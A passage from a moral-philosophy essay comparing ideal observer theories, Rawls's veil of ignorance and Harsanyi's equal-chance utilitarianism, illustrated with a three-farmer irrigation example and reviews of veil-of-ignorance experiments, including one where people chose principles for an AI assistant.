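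Even if the observer is possible, people still have to find out how it would react. In an article on Hume that Kawall quotes, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objected that we cannot even begin to anticipate its reactions, because it takes account of subtle and long-term effects that are hidden from us. Two people who disagree about the effects of someone's character would disagree in the same way about the observer's reaction to it, so appealing to the observer would not give them a common standard.

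Kawall replies that we can predict a reaction without sharing the point of view behind it, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to navigate by echoes. He also rejects the demand for certainty, which most philosophers of knowledge have dropped in other subjects. Nobody has given us a reason to believe that an ideal observer's reaction to a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is possible, and admirable, well-informed people do not treat such facts as relevant. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. Kawall thinks we have good grounds to believe that an ideal observer with virtues like hers would approve of her work, and that critics should have to explain why more information would change its mind.

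Kawall is persuasive about torture and about feeding the hungry. The comparison with bats is weaker. A zoologist can watch a bat and discover that her prediction was wrong, but nobody can check a prediction about an ideal observer that way. We can test it only against the judgments of other informed people, and in hard cases those people disagree. Kawall concedes that in complex cases we may lack crucial knowledge and judge badly, but he considers this a human limit that any plausible moral theory has to accept. He notes that utilitarians also struggle to predict the effects of actions.

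The observer's lack of passion raises a different difficulty. An observer that feels nothing could know that 10,000 people are hungry, imagine their hunger perfectly and have no reaction. Harrison made this objection too. According to Campbell, Harrison preferred Smith's spectator, whose sympathy stirs up passion. In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Rankin (2010) reads Harrison's own theory of ideal reactions as keeping the dispassionate judge, and argues that the judge needs passions because they motivate action.

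Firth's defender could reply that approval need not be an emotion, or that the observer should lose only the emotions that distort judgment. The second reply seems better. The councillor has to get over her fury with her brother-in-law, but she can still care whether houses flood. If the observer may keep a general concern like this, though, it would help to know how strong it is and what it is for. On this point, Firth says only that the observer is "otherwise normal".

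### A modest observer and a benevolent one

Ben-Moshe thinks Firth idealized his observer so much that it is no longer clear why its decisions should bind or motivate us. He returns to Smith and asks what standard actual people could build from their dealings with one another. He is less interested than Firth in what moral words mean and mainly wants to know what makes a moral judgment correct.

On his account, the spectator develops in two stages. People first correct their misinformation and restrain their self-interest, which produces a spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly. In a slaveholding society, this spectator might consider the interests of "all concerned" but count only the slaveholders. At the second stage, people count everyone an action affects. The resulting universal spectator can condemn slavery and still allow harmless differences in manners, such as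 the greater politeness that Smith thought the French court expected.

Ben-Moshe also finds a more demanding kind of imagination later in Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. In Part I, the spectator imagines himself in another person's situation, whereas in Part VII he imagines being that person in that situation. The nephew in the care-home garden might judge better if he could imagine being his aunt, because he would have to imagine her afternoon with her pleasures instead of his own horror.

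This modest observer is easier to consult than Firth's, and it offers a reply to the charge that Smith's spectator merely repeats local prejudice. The move to the second stage is doubtful, however. Ben-Moshe says we must not arbitrarily limit whose interests count, but a slaveholder would deny that his limit was arbitrary. To show that the slaveholder is wrong, we may need a moral judgment that the spectator was supposed to provide. Ben-Moshe recognizes the general danger, and says it would be circular to define the right conditions for judgment as those that produce the right results.

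Campbell keeps an idealized observer but changes nearly everything about it. His observer knows all the relevant facts, is rational and benevolent, and otherwise has the simplest psychology compatible with these traits. By benevolence he means an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Philosophers had often mentioned such an observer without defending it at length. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that a person choosing between his own happiness and other people's should be as impartial as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". R. M. Hare cited Firth as a supporter of the benevolent version, although Firth had considered and rejected it.

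Campbell thinks that an observer who cares about everyone's welfare does not need omnipercipience. His example is a friend who loathes beetroot chips and may never have imagined enjoying them, but who buys them for Campbell because he knows Campbell likes them. The example shows that someone can act on another person's interests without imagining that person's experience, but the friend has no competing interests to weigh. If he had to choose between two people's losses, he would need to know how much each loss mattered. Campbell stipulates that his observer knows this, and he expects that a completed neuroscience could in principle tell us how experiences affect welfare.

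Harrison argued in 1971 that building character traits into the observer makes the theory circular. He would be right if benevolence meant caring about what is morally good, but Campbell defines it as care for welfare, which does not mention moral goodness. Firth had also said that adding love and compassion would not be a logical mistake. Campbell recommends a revised concept of moral value and does not claim to report what people already mean by moral words. The fact that many people mean something else is therefore no objection to him, though he must persuade them to adopt his concept.

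Some people will hesitate to accept Campbell's results. He arrives at a form of utilitarianism in which only welfare is morally valuable in itself. He accepts what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He also wants to replace most talk of right, wrong and duty with comparisons of better and worse.

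His observer would give the three farmers a clearer answer than Firth's would. It would ignore the totals of 24 and 20 and ask how much welfare each plan would produce. If the third farmer's children would go hungry under Plan A while the others bought their tractor, it would favour Plan B. If the third farmer had plenty of savings and the first needed the money for her mother's care, it could favour Plan A. A promise to the first farmer would matter only for its effects on welfare, so if breaking it made things even slightly better overall, the observer would want the others to break it.

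## The veil of ignorance and the equal chance of being anyone

Rawls wanted an alternative to utilitarianism because he thought it could not protect citizens' basic rights from calculations like the one that would lead Campbell's observer to break a promise. Firth and Campbell gave an observer all the relevant facts, but Rawls took facts away from the people who have to choose.

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, used taxes to explain the purpose of the veil of ignorance. A man who knows that he is rich may find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knows that he is poor will probably propose the opposite. The veil removes the knowledge that both proposals depend on.

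### What the parties know and what they want

The parties in the original position choose their principles once and for all. The veil hides their sex, race, class, talents and idea of a good life. Rawls also hid whether they like taking risks, which generation they belong to and how rich their society is. The parties keep general knowledge, such as how markets work and how people acquire a sense of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also know that resources are moderately scarce and that people's altruism is limited.

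Rawls argued that someone can choose without knowing what she wants from life, because some goods are useful for almost any life. He called them primary goods, and they include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions of self-respect. A party who turns out not to want the income can refuse it, so she loses nothing by securing it.

Each party tries to get as many of these goods as possible for herself, without envying the others. Rawls knew that this mutual disinterest made his theory look selfish. He answered that it describes only the imaginary parties, and that real citizens who accept the principles may care a great deal about one another. He also left benevolence out for a practical reason, because a theorist who includes it has to say how strong it is.

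Rawls thought that mutual disinterest combined with ignorance "achieves much the same purpose as benevolence". A party who wants to protect herself has to protect everyone she might turn out to be. She will not propose that rights depend on skin colour, because she cannot tell whether such a rule would help or harm her. For the same reason, she cannot bargain for terms that favour her. All the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so one of them, picked at random, could choose for the rest.

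The veil leaves one opening for self-interest. The parties know that they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. Rawls had to change his assumption about their motives to prevent this. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that the parties are complete egoists until saving comes up, when they suddenly become altruists. The objection is fair, and it shows that ignorance makes a self-interested chooser impartial only towards people she might turn out to be.

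### Two principles and the reasons for caution

Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. He called this last requirement the difference principle. The liberties take priority, so a government may not offer poorer citizens higher wages in exchange for their right to vote.

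The parties could reach the difference principle by starting from equality, since nobody behind the veil can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less. They then notice that some inequalities would leave everyone better off, for instance by covering the cost of long training. As they do not envy one another, they allow these inequalities, but whoever gains least has a kind of veto. Suppose an equal division of the water would give each of the three farmers a harvest of 5. The parties would accept Plan B, under which even the third farmer would get 6, but not Plan A, which would leave him with 2.

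The main rival to Rawls's principles was the principle of average utility, which requires institutions to maximize people's average satisfaction. Rawls thought it a stronger rival than total utility because maximizing the total could favour an ever larger population even as lives got worse, which a self-interested party has no reason to want.

Rawls gave three reasons why the parties would not gamble on the principle of average utility. They have no evidence from which to estimate their chances of being rich or poor. They care little about what they might gain above the secure minimum that the two principles provide. And under average utility they might end up in a position they could not tolerate, such as serfdom.

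Rawls illustrated the danger with a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society. The slaveholder adds that he would have chosen average utility in the original position, even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. Rawls could not object that nobody ever took that risk, since his own agreement is equally hypothetical. He had to show that the parties would reject the slaveholder's principle.

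Rawls's best argument is that the parties must be able to keep their agreement, however things turn out. He doubted that anyone could promise in good faith to accept a lifelong loss of freedom so that other people could have more. He called this problem the strains of commitment. The argument is strong against slavery but weaker against a society that guarantees everyone's liberties and then lets some incomes fall a little to raise the average. In a preface dated 1990, Rawls called the case for the difference principle "less evident" than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity. He added that his theory would achieve its primary aim if the parties preferred his two principles, taken together, to average utility alone.

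### What maximin does and does not explain

Rawls used maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, to organize his three reasons for caution. It makes sense to look first at the worst outcome if a chooser cannot estimate the chances, has little to gain above the minimum and might lose everything. Summaries of Rawls often say that his parties follow maximin, and he did write that a person would choose the two principles for a society in which his enemy was going to assign him his place. But the parties do not believe that they have such an enemy, and Rawls said that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty".

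Rawls based liberty's priority over income on the parties' interest in remaining free to form and revise their own aims. Maximin does not explain this priority, and it plays no part in the argument from equality to the difference principle. That argument relies on the veto of those who gain least.

Rawls himself discussed an odd consequence of the rule. If a Plan C gave the first two farmers harvests of 100 each and the third 5.9, maximin would still select Plan B, because its smallest harvest, 6, is more than 5.9. In Rawls's own example, whether the better-off gain a billion dollars depends on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that such choices do not arise in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunity, where competition and education tend to reduce large gaps.

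That may be true, but utilitarians defend themselves in much the same way. When critics say that utilitarianism could justify slavery, utilitarians answer that slavery never maximizes happiness in the real world. Rawls accepted that both theories depend on general facts about society, and claimed only that his depends on them less. He seems right about the basic liberties, which his first principle protects directly, but on income his theory depends on those facts about as much as utilitarianism does.

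### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi published a similar device in 1953, four years before Rawls first published his. Harsanyi's example is a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is rich under capitalism and would be at best a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, the man must choose between the two systems as if he had the same chance of being anyone in them, from the best-off person to the worst-off.

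Suppose the society has *n* members, whose utilities under some arrangement are *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ. The chooser has a probability of 1/*n* of being each of them, so his expected utility is

(1/*n*) × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ).

If a chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in a society, his expected utility equals the society's average utility. A rational chooser who maximizes his expected utility will therefore pick the arrangement with the highest average, even if he cares only about himself. Harsanyi thus derives utilitarianism from the same kind of self-interested choice that led Rawls to his two principles.

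Harsanyi measured utility from people's choices between gambles, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a certain harvest of 6 and a coin toss between 2 and 12. Then 6 is halfway between 2 and 12 on his utility scale, although the midpoint in grain is 7. A more cautious farmer might accept a certain harvest of 5 instead of the same coin toss.

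Rawls objected that such a scale mixes people's attitudes to gambling into the definition of justice, where they do not belong. Harsanyi answered that the gambles people accept show how much things matter to them. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 probably does so because he badly needs a large sum and would hardly miss a small one.

### The irrigation budget behind the veil

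We can now let one of the three farmers choose between the plans without knowing which farm is hers. Rawls would not have used his principles this way, because he intended them for basic institutions and said explicitly that they do not cover the division of particular goods among known individuals. The example simplifies his theory, but it shows what ignorance contributes to the choice and what it does not settle.

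| Basis of the choice | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harvest | 8 | 6.67 | A |
| Worst harvest (maximin) | 2 | 6 | B |
| Total utility, if utility is the square root of the harvest | 8.04 | 7.74 | A |
| Total utility, if utility is the natural logarithm of the harvest | 5.48 | 5.68 | B |

Dividing the totals by three would give the averages in Harsanyi's formula without changing the order. In each of the last two rows, an extra unit is worth more to a farmer with a small harvest than to one with a large harvest, but how much more differs between the rows. On the square-root scale, the third farmer gains 1.04 when Plan B raises his harvest from 2 to 6, while the other two lose 1.33 between them. On the logarithmic scale, he gains 1.10 and they lose only 0.90.

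In exchange for an equal chance of being any farmer under Plan A, the chooser would accept a guaranteed harvest of about 7.2 on the square-root scale and about 6.2 on the logarithmic scale. Plan B is worth about 6.7 on either scale, because its harvests are so similar that there is hardly any risk.

All four rows have the same veil and the same harvests, and the last two also have the same chances. The veil keeps the chooser from favouring her own farm, but her choice still depends on an assumption about how she should treat risk. Rawls could not let the parties rely on their own attitudes to risk, since he had hidden those from them. He said that his principles must be rational for anyone whose dislike of uncertainty about her fundamental interests is "within the normal range". He also acknowledged that with enough aversion to risk, a version of average utility would come very close to the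 difference principle in economic matters.

Suppose a harvest of 6 is enough for a decent year, anything above it buys small luxuries, and a harvest of 2 means selling the farm. Two of Rawls's reasons for caution now apply, and Plan B looks clearly better. But on a utility scale that reflects these facts, the gap between 2 and 6 is huge and the gap between 6 and 12 is very small, so Harsanyi's chooser will also prefer Plan B. Harsanyi claimed that maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximizing expected utility leads to nearly the same choices.

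The choice would also look different if the farmers drew lots for the farms every spring. Over many years Plan A would give each of them an average of about 8 units a year, so even the unluckiest farmer would have some reason to accept it, provided he could survive the bad years. Rawls found an argument of this kind in the economist Francis Edgeworth, who thought that always maximizing utility would probably be best for each person in the long run. Rawls replied that social positions do not rotate like this. The third farmer will probably have the same land next year, and if a country abolishes its tariffs on imported food, landowners may lose and industrial workers gain for good.

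### Whether the parties may use probabilities

Both men agreed that if the parties assign probabilities at all, equal ones are reasonable. Rawls denied that they should assign any. He held that a probability can support a serious decision only if it is based on known facts, which the parties behind the veil lack. He also argued that they must justify their choice to their descendants, and that a guess would not justify risking their descendants' liberty.

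Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and if you choose the second, as if the chance is no better than even. A person who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome were almost certain. In the irrigation case, a chooser who cared only about the size of the harvest would prefer Plan B only if she put her chance of being the third farmer above one half. Harsanyi could see no justification for such pessimism. He added that if the original position had really happened, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that their ancestors had given that person's interests too much weight.

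The bets show that a person's choices can reveal probabilities, but not that the parties have any reason to rely on those probabilities when their liberty is at risk and a safe alternative is available. Harsanyi made a better argument in a footnote, where he said that equal chances need not be an estimate of anything, since they can express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. This answers Rawls's demand for evidence. But it also supports his complaint that the equal chances indirectly stipulate utilitarianism, because the chooser has to adopt a moral principle before she calculates.

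Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had made a technical mistake in decision theory. Harsanyi wanted an impersonal standpoint, whereas Rawls wanted one that also expressed autonomy and reciprocity. Rawls openly designed the original position to fit convictions people already hold. "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution," he wrote, though he also expected people to revise some of those convictions.

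Harsanyi tried to show that maximin leads to results nobody could want. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however small the risk. This is a good objection to maximin as a general rule, but Rawls had already said that maximin was not a general rule. The traveller can estimate the risk of a crash and cares a great deal about the better job, so Rawls's reasons for caution do not apply.

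Harsanyi's medical example is harder to dismiss. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. With treatment, one, who is otherwise healthy, would recover completely, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, whereas common sense favours the patient who would benefit more.

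Rawls replied in a 1974 article, which Harsanyi quotes, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He recast the example as a question of national policy, asking whether scarce medical staff should give priority to the patients they can help most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked what number of people would separate small cases from large ones.

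The question about numbers misses Rawls's point, since he distinguished institutions from gifts to particular people, not large groups from small ones. But a health service is an institution, so the policy example still needs an answer. Rawls could reply that he identified the worst-off by their share of social goods such as income and opportunity, and classed health as a natural good that institutions control less directly. The difference principle would then not automatically favour the cancer patient, but it would also give little guidance on who should get the antibiotic.

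Rawls had another objection to equal chances that does not depend on how anyone estimates them. Normally a person judges her prospects by her own aims. Harsanyi's chooser instead values each position by the aims of whoever occupies it, as if she had no aims of her own. Suppose one position belongs to a former believer whom the state pressured into giving up her religion, and who now feels perfectly satisfied. Harsanyi's chooser must count that satisfaction in full. Rawls's parties know that they may have a religion, though not which one, and they want to protect it from this kind of pressure.

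Harsanyi thought that a chooser has to adopt other people's tastes to judge fairly. If a dormitory is going to serve a lot of fish, the judge should consider whether the students like fish, regardless of the judge's own taste. He believed that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so I would have your preferences if I had your biology and history. He is right about the fish, but the believer's case is harder because the pressure has changed the preferences that the chooser is supposed to consult.

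### Harsanyi's theorem without a veil

Harsanyi also had an argument for adding up utilities that requires no veil and no equal chances. It is the aggregation theorem, from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a set of gambles over what might happen to them. It has three assumptions:

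- For each person, the ranking of the gambles from better to worse for that person follows the rules of expected utility theory. One of these rules is that if a first gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
- The ranking of the gambles from better to worse overall follows the same rules.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

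These assumptions imply that the overall ranking matches a sum of individual utilities, measured on suitably chosen scales. The result is surprising because none of the assumptions involves addition.

Critics have questioned the assumptions, including the one about the overall ranking. Suppose two equally sick patients need the same kidney. Giving it to either seems equally good, yet many people think tossing a coin would be better than just handing it to one of them. Expected utility theory does not allow this if the only outcomes that count are who lives and who dies, because a gamble between two equally good outcomes cannot be better than both.

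The phrase "suitably chosen scales" also matters because the theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. If we double all the numbers on the third farmer's scale, they still describe his choices between gambles correctly, but he now counts for twice as much in the sum. For this reason, the economist John Weymark called Harsanyi's rules "weighted utilitarian" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), and Greaves accepts that criticism.

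Sen and Weymark had a deeper objection. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi added up numbers derived from choices between gambles, without showing that the two are the same. Suppose that every extra unit of harvest does each farmer the same amount of good, but that the farmers dislike risk so much that their choices between gambles follow the logarithmic scale. Plan B then has the higher total on Harsanyi's method, 5.68 to 5.48, but a utilitarian would choose Plan A because it produces more well-being, 24 to 20.

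Harsanyi never accepted the distinction. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he said that Sen would have us act as good utilitarians while using terms that disguise the fact. Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She suggests that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning. People could say that one life was going better than another, but nothing settled whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word one reasonable precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities, and his dispute with Sen was largely about words.

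Her account explains well why the two men kept misunderstanding each other. It is less convincing when a comparison of gains seems clear before anyone mentions gambling. Most people would say that going from hunger to enough food is a bigger improvement than going from enough to plenty, whether the farmer is reckless or timid. If the third farmer turns down a risky plan, he may need the grain badly or just hate taking chances, and his choices between gambles do not show which.

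## Experiments that hide people's own position from them

No one can tell from a single choice whether the third farmer needs the grain or just dislikes gambling, but an experimenter can change his situation and see whether his choice changes too. Since the 1970s, economists, political scientists and psychologists have asked people to divide money, choose rules or decide whose life to save without knowing which position they would occupy. The results bear on whether this ignorance stops people from favouring themselves, and on what they choose instead.

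In 1979, Curtis had people divide three dollars between the better and the worse scorer on a motor skill test. Hörisch (2008) reports in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* that 13% of those who knew which scorer they were followed maximin, compared with 52% of those who did not know. This is hardly surprising, and it would be more impressive if people still decided impartially after learning their position. Some later experimenters tested whether they do.

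Laboratory veils also hide much less than Rawls's does. Participants still know their sex, politics and ambitions, and usually stand to gain or lose only a small sum.

### Groups that guaranteed a minimum income

Rawls expected the parties behind the veil to agree unanimously and to choose the difference principle. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested both predictions. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reported on 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

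In a typical session, five students learned about four principles for distributing income. The first, the difference principle, maximizes the lowest income, and the second maximizes the average. The other two maximize the average while either guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The students discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and tried to agree unanimously on one by secret ballot. The experimenters then picked a distribution that fitted the group's principle and randomly assigned each student an income from it.

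Nearly every group agreed on a principle. The seven exceptions were all in Poland, where the experimenters called for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. But of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose Rawls's. Ten chose to maximize the average with no guaranteed minimum, and 78% chose to maximize it with one.

The discussions show that students liked the floor because they wanted nobody to starve but also wanted people to have a reason to work. One student reasoned that people in tiny houses near Ocean City would want the highest possible minimum while guests at the Carousel Hotel would not, and settled on a floor. In North America the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, just above a notional poverty line of $10,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote Hare, who compared this kind of protection to fire insurance. Homeowners pay to avoid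 ruin, but they do not give up every other advantage to make their worst outcome slightly better.

This is clear evidence against the prediction that people will follow the difference principle. It is weaker evidence against Harsanyi, because a floor may well produce the highest average utility even if it doesn't produce the highest average income. The outcome under the floor principle also depends on where people set the floor. The three farmers would choose Plan B if they set the minimum harvest at 5 and Plan A if they set it at 2.

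Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the procedure to see whether the result depended on its details. In some sessions they widened the spread of incomes, in others they credited each student with $40 and asked the group how to distribute losses, and in others they removed every mention of justice from the instructions. A Polish team repeated the basic experiment under a communist government, and nine of its 12 successful groups chose a floor, as did all 14 North American groups under the same experimental conditions.

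The students still knew who they were, and one mentioned planning to earn a great deal of money after the age of fifty. To make such plans less relevant, the experimenters told some groups that their income would depend on an unspecified task, which turned out to be correcting spelling mistakes in the prose of the sociologist Talcott Parsons.

### Insurance or concern for others

A student who votes for an income floor may care about whoever ends up poor, or may only be insuring herself. Hörisch designed an experiment to separate these motives. Each participant started with 12 units and decided how many the holder of a favourable role should transfer to the holder of an unfavourable one. Each unit lost half its value when transferred, so equality required a transfer of 8 units and left each person with only 4.

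Some participants knew that they had the favourable role. Others had an equal chance of getting either role, and another person took the remaining one. In a third version, participants faced the same odds, but nobody took the other role and its money was not paid out, so any transfer could only be insurance against getting the less favourable role.

| What the participant knew | Average transfer, all | Men | Women |
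|---|---|---|---|
| She had the favourable role | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Equal chance of either role, with another person in the other | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Equal chance of either role, with nobody in the other | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |

Hiding people's roles roughly doubled what they transferred. But people who had only themselves to protect transferred nearly as much, so most of the apparent generosity behind this veil could have been caution. Women, however, transferred noticeably more when another person was involved. Only 40 women made that choice, all at one German university, so the difference between the sexes needs more evidence.

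Few participants of either sex followed maximin. Behind the veil, 13.7% chose complete equality and 27.5% transferred nothing. When nobody else was affected, 4.2% chose complete equality. In the published version, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) concluded that many people choose more equal shares both as insurance and because they care about equality.

*Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment in which Kameda and colleagues asked people to distribute money among three others and, separately, to choose lotteries for themselves. The two sets of choices matched closely. People who protected the worst-off stranger also tended to pick the lottery with the best minimum prize, and those who maximized the strangers' total preferred riskier lotteries with higher returns. A disinterested judge may therefore let her own attitude to risk influence her decisions for other people, and neither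 Smith's spectator nor Firth's observer is designed to prevent this.

Defenders of Rawls can object that small sums of money are a poor test of his argument, because a student who draws the lowest payment only goes home with less. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang tried to make the loss more serious. They used much the same division as Hörisch, with options running from 240 for one person and nothing for the other to 80 each. Participants then earned more money by moving sliders on a screen to their exact midpoint, which was much easier with a numerical scale. In one version, only people who had received at least 75 in the division could see the scale.

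Most participants in that version chose 80 each, the only option that gave both people the scale. When Teng and colleagues reduced the disadvantage of not having it, more than a third still followed the difference principle. The experiment supports Rawls's claim that people become cautious when they might lose something they need for everything else. It does not show that they follow maximin as a rule, because the equal division could also give the highest average earnings, in which case Harsanyi would have predicted the same choice. Each slider earned 30 units, so equality maximized expected earnings for anyone who expected to complete at least three more sliders with the scale than without it.

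### A harvest with an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest test of whether people keep their choices after learning their own position. In five online studies, 2,508 people played a harvesting game. Each participant collected trees for a cash bonus alongside three other players, who were really computer programs, and an AI assistant that could add to anyone's harvest. The four players had fields of very different quality.

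Each participant had to choose the principle the assistant would follow. The assistant could either "collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others learned this only afterwards.

| Study | Participants recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
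|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, described in words and charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants steered a figure around a virtual field | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

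An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the informed participants chose that principle, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The interval in study 1 is so wide that 9.3 is only a rough estimate, and the two large studies give a better estimate of the effect.

Weidinger and colleagues asked people to explain their choices and had raters check the answers for references to fairness or equality. In study 1, these references accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for 2.5% or less. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

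The percentages are weaker support for this than they look, because participants gave their reasons after choosing. Someone who has just told an assistant to help the most disadvantaged will naturally call that choice fair, whatever led her to it. In four of the five studies, participants randomly placed behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than informed participants did, which is better evidence. The exception was study 4, where participants knew that no other human could benefit, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off. Insurance would easily explain that, though a habit of fairness might too, since some participants talked about being fair to the programs.

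After the game, the researchers randomly assigned each person a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The choices of people whose earlier principle had helped them but would now help somebody else were the most revealing. In study 2, among those who had chosen the principle of helping the worst-off and now had a good field, 66% of the veil group kept it, compared with 30% of the informed group. Many informed participants had presumably chosen that principle because they had a poor field, and dropped it when they got a good one.

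The veil thus seems to lead people to choices that they keep even after learning where their self-interest lies, at least for a few minutes, but only for one of the two principles. Among people who had chosen to maximize the total and then moved to a poor field, only 29% of the veil group kept their choice, about the same as the 33% of informed participants. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their choice. Across both kinds of switch, people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice in studies 1 to 3, but the difference was not significant in studies 4 and 5.

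### Choices about lives

Psychologists who study moral dilemmas have used the veil differently, and their participants usually favour saving the greatest number. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Most people reject the push. Before judging the case, some participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want for themselves. The push would give them a five-in-six chance of surviving, compared with one in six without it.

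These participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, which did not ask them to imagine being anyone in particular, and were more likely than other participants to approve of the push. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity.

The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's positions as well as impartiality, so any of these might have caused the shift. To check, the researchers used a case in which a self-driving car can either kill nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined having the fair odds, a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian. Another did an equally complicated exercise with a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. The group given the fair odds was more likely to approve of swerving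 afterwards, which suggests that the impartiality of the odds mattered.

During a peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, 414 Americans and then another 1,256 judged a more pressing case, in which a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives first and a 25-year-old moments later. Either would live to 80 with the ventilator, so giving it to the younger patient saves 55 years of life instead of 15. But some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it does not discriminate by age.

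Some participants first imagined that they had a 50% chance of being each patient. Of these, 65.8% thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53.2% of people who did not do the exercise. In the larger study the figures were 61.2% and 53.0%. More people failed the comprehension questions after the longer exercise, which might have distorted the comparison, but the difference remained when the analysis included everyone.

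The change was most striking among participants aged 60 or over. Without the exercise, only 33% approved of favouring the younger patient, far fewer than among younger adults. After it, 62% did, and age no longer predicted people's answers. These participants knew their own age throughout, so the exercise seems to have reduced a self-serving preference without hiding anything from them. However, this age group included only 110 people, and some of them may have supported "first come, first served" on principle. The exercise also spelled out how many years each patient stood to gain, which may itself have influenced their answers.

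Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, argue that the veil should not give people a selfish reason to maximize the number saved. In the self-driving car case, people with a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian are safer if the car swerves. Martin and colleagues instead propose even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that neither choice is safer for the participant. Participants given these odds still became more willing to save the larger group.

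Martin and colleagues are right that a choice made under uneven odds is weak evidence of concern for others, but this fails as a criticism of Harsanyi's model. He wanted each person to count equally, so with nine pedestrians and one passenger, the chance of being a pedestrian has to be nine in ten. Even odds would give the passenger as much weight as all nine pedestrians together. Huang and colleagues also measured what people thought about the ordinary dilemma afterwards, when they could no longer choose by the odds.

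Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, compared a veil that gives people no odds, as Rawls wanted, with one that gives them equal chances, as Harsanyi wanted. They tested both on the same Italian participants and added a maximin option to the usual choice between passenger and pedestrians. Both the veils and the order in which people received the information affected their judgments. When people learned their own role in the accident, they became less willing to save the greater number.

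### Why the experiments favour different principles

The veil seemed to lead people to help the worst-off in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments, but to maximize the total in Huang and colleagues'. Much of this conflict comes from differences in the options participants were given.

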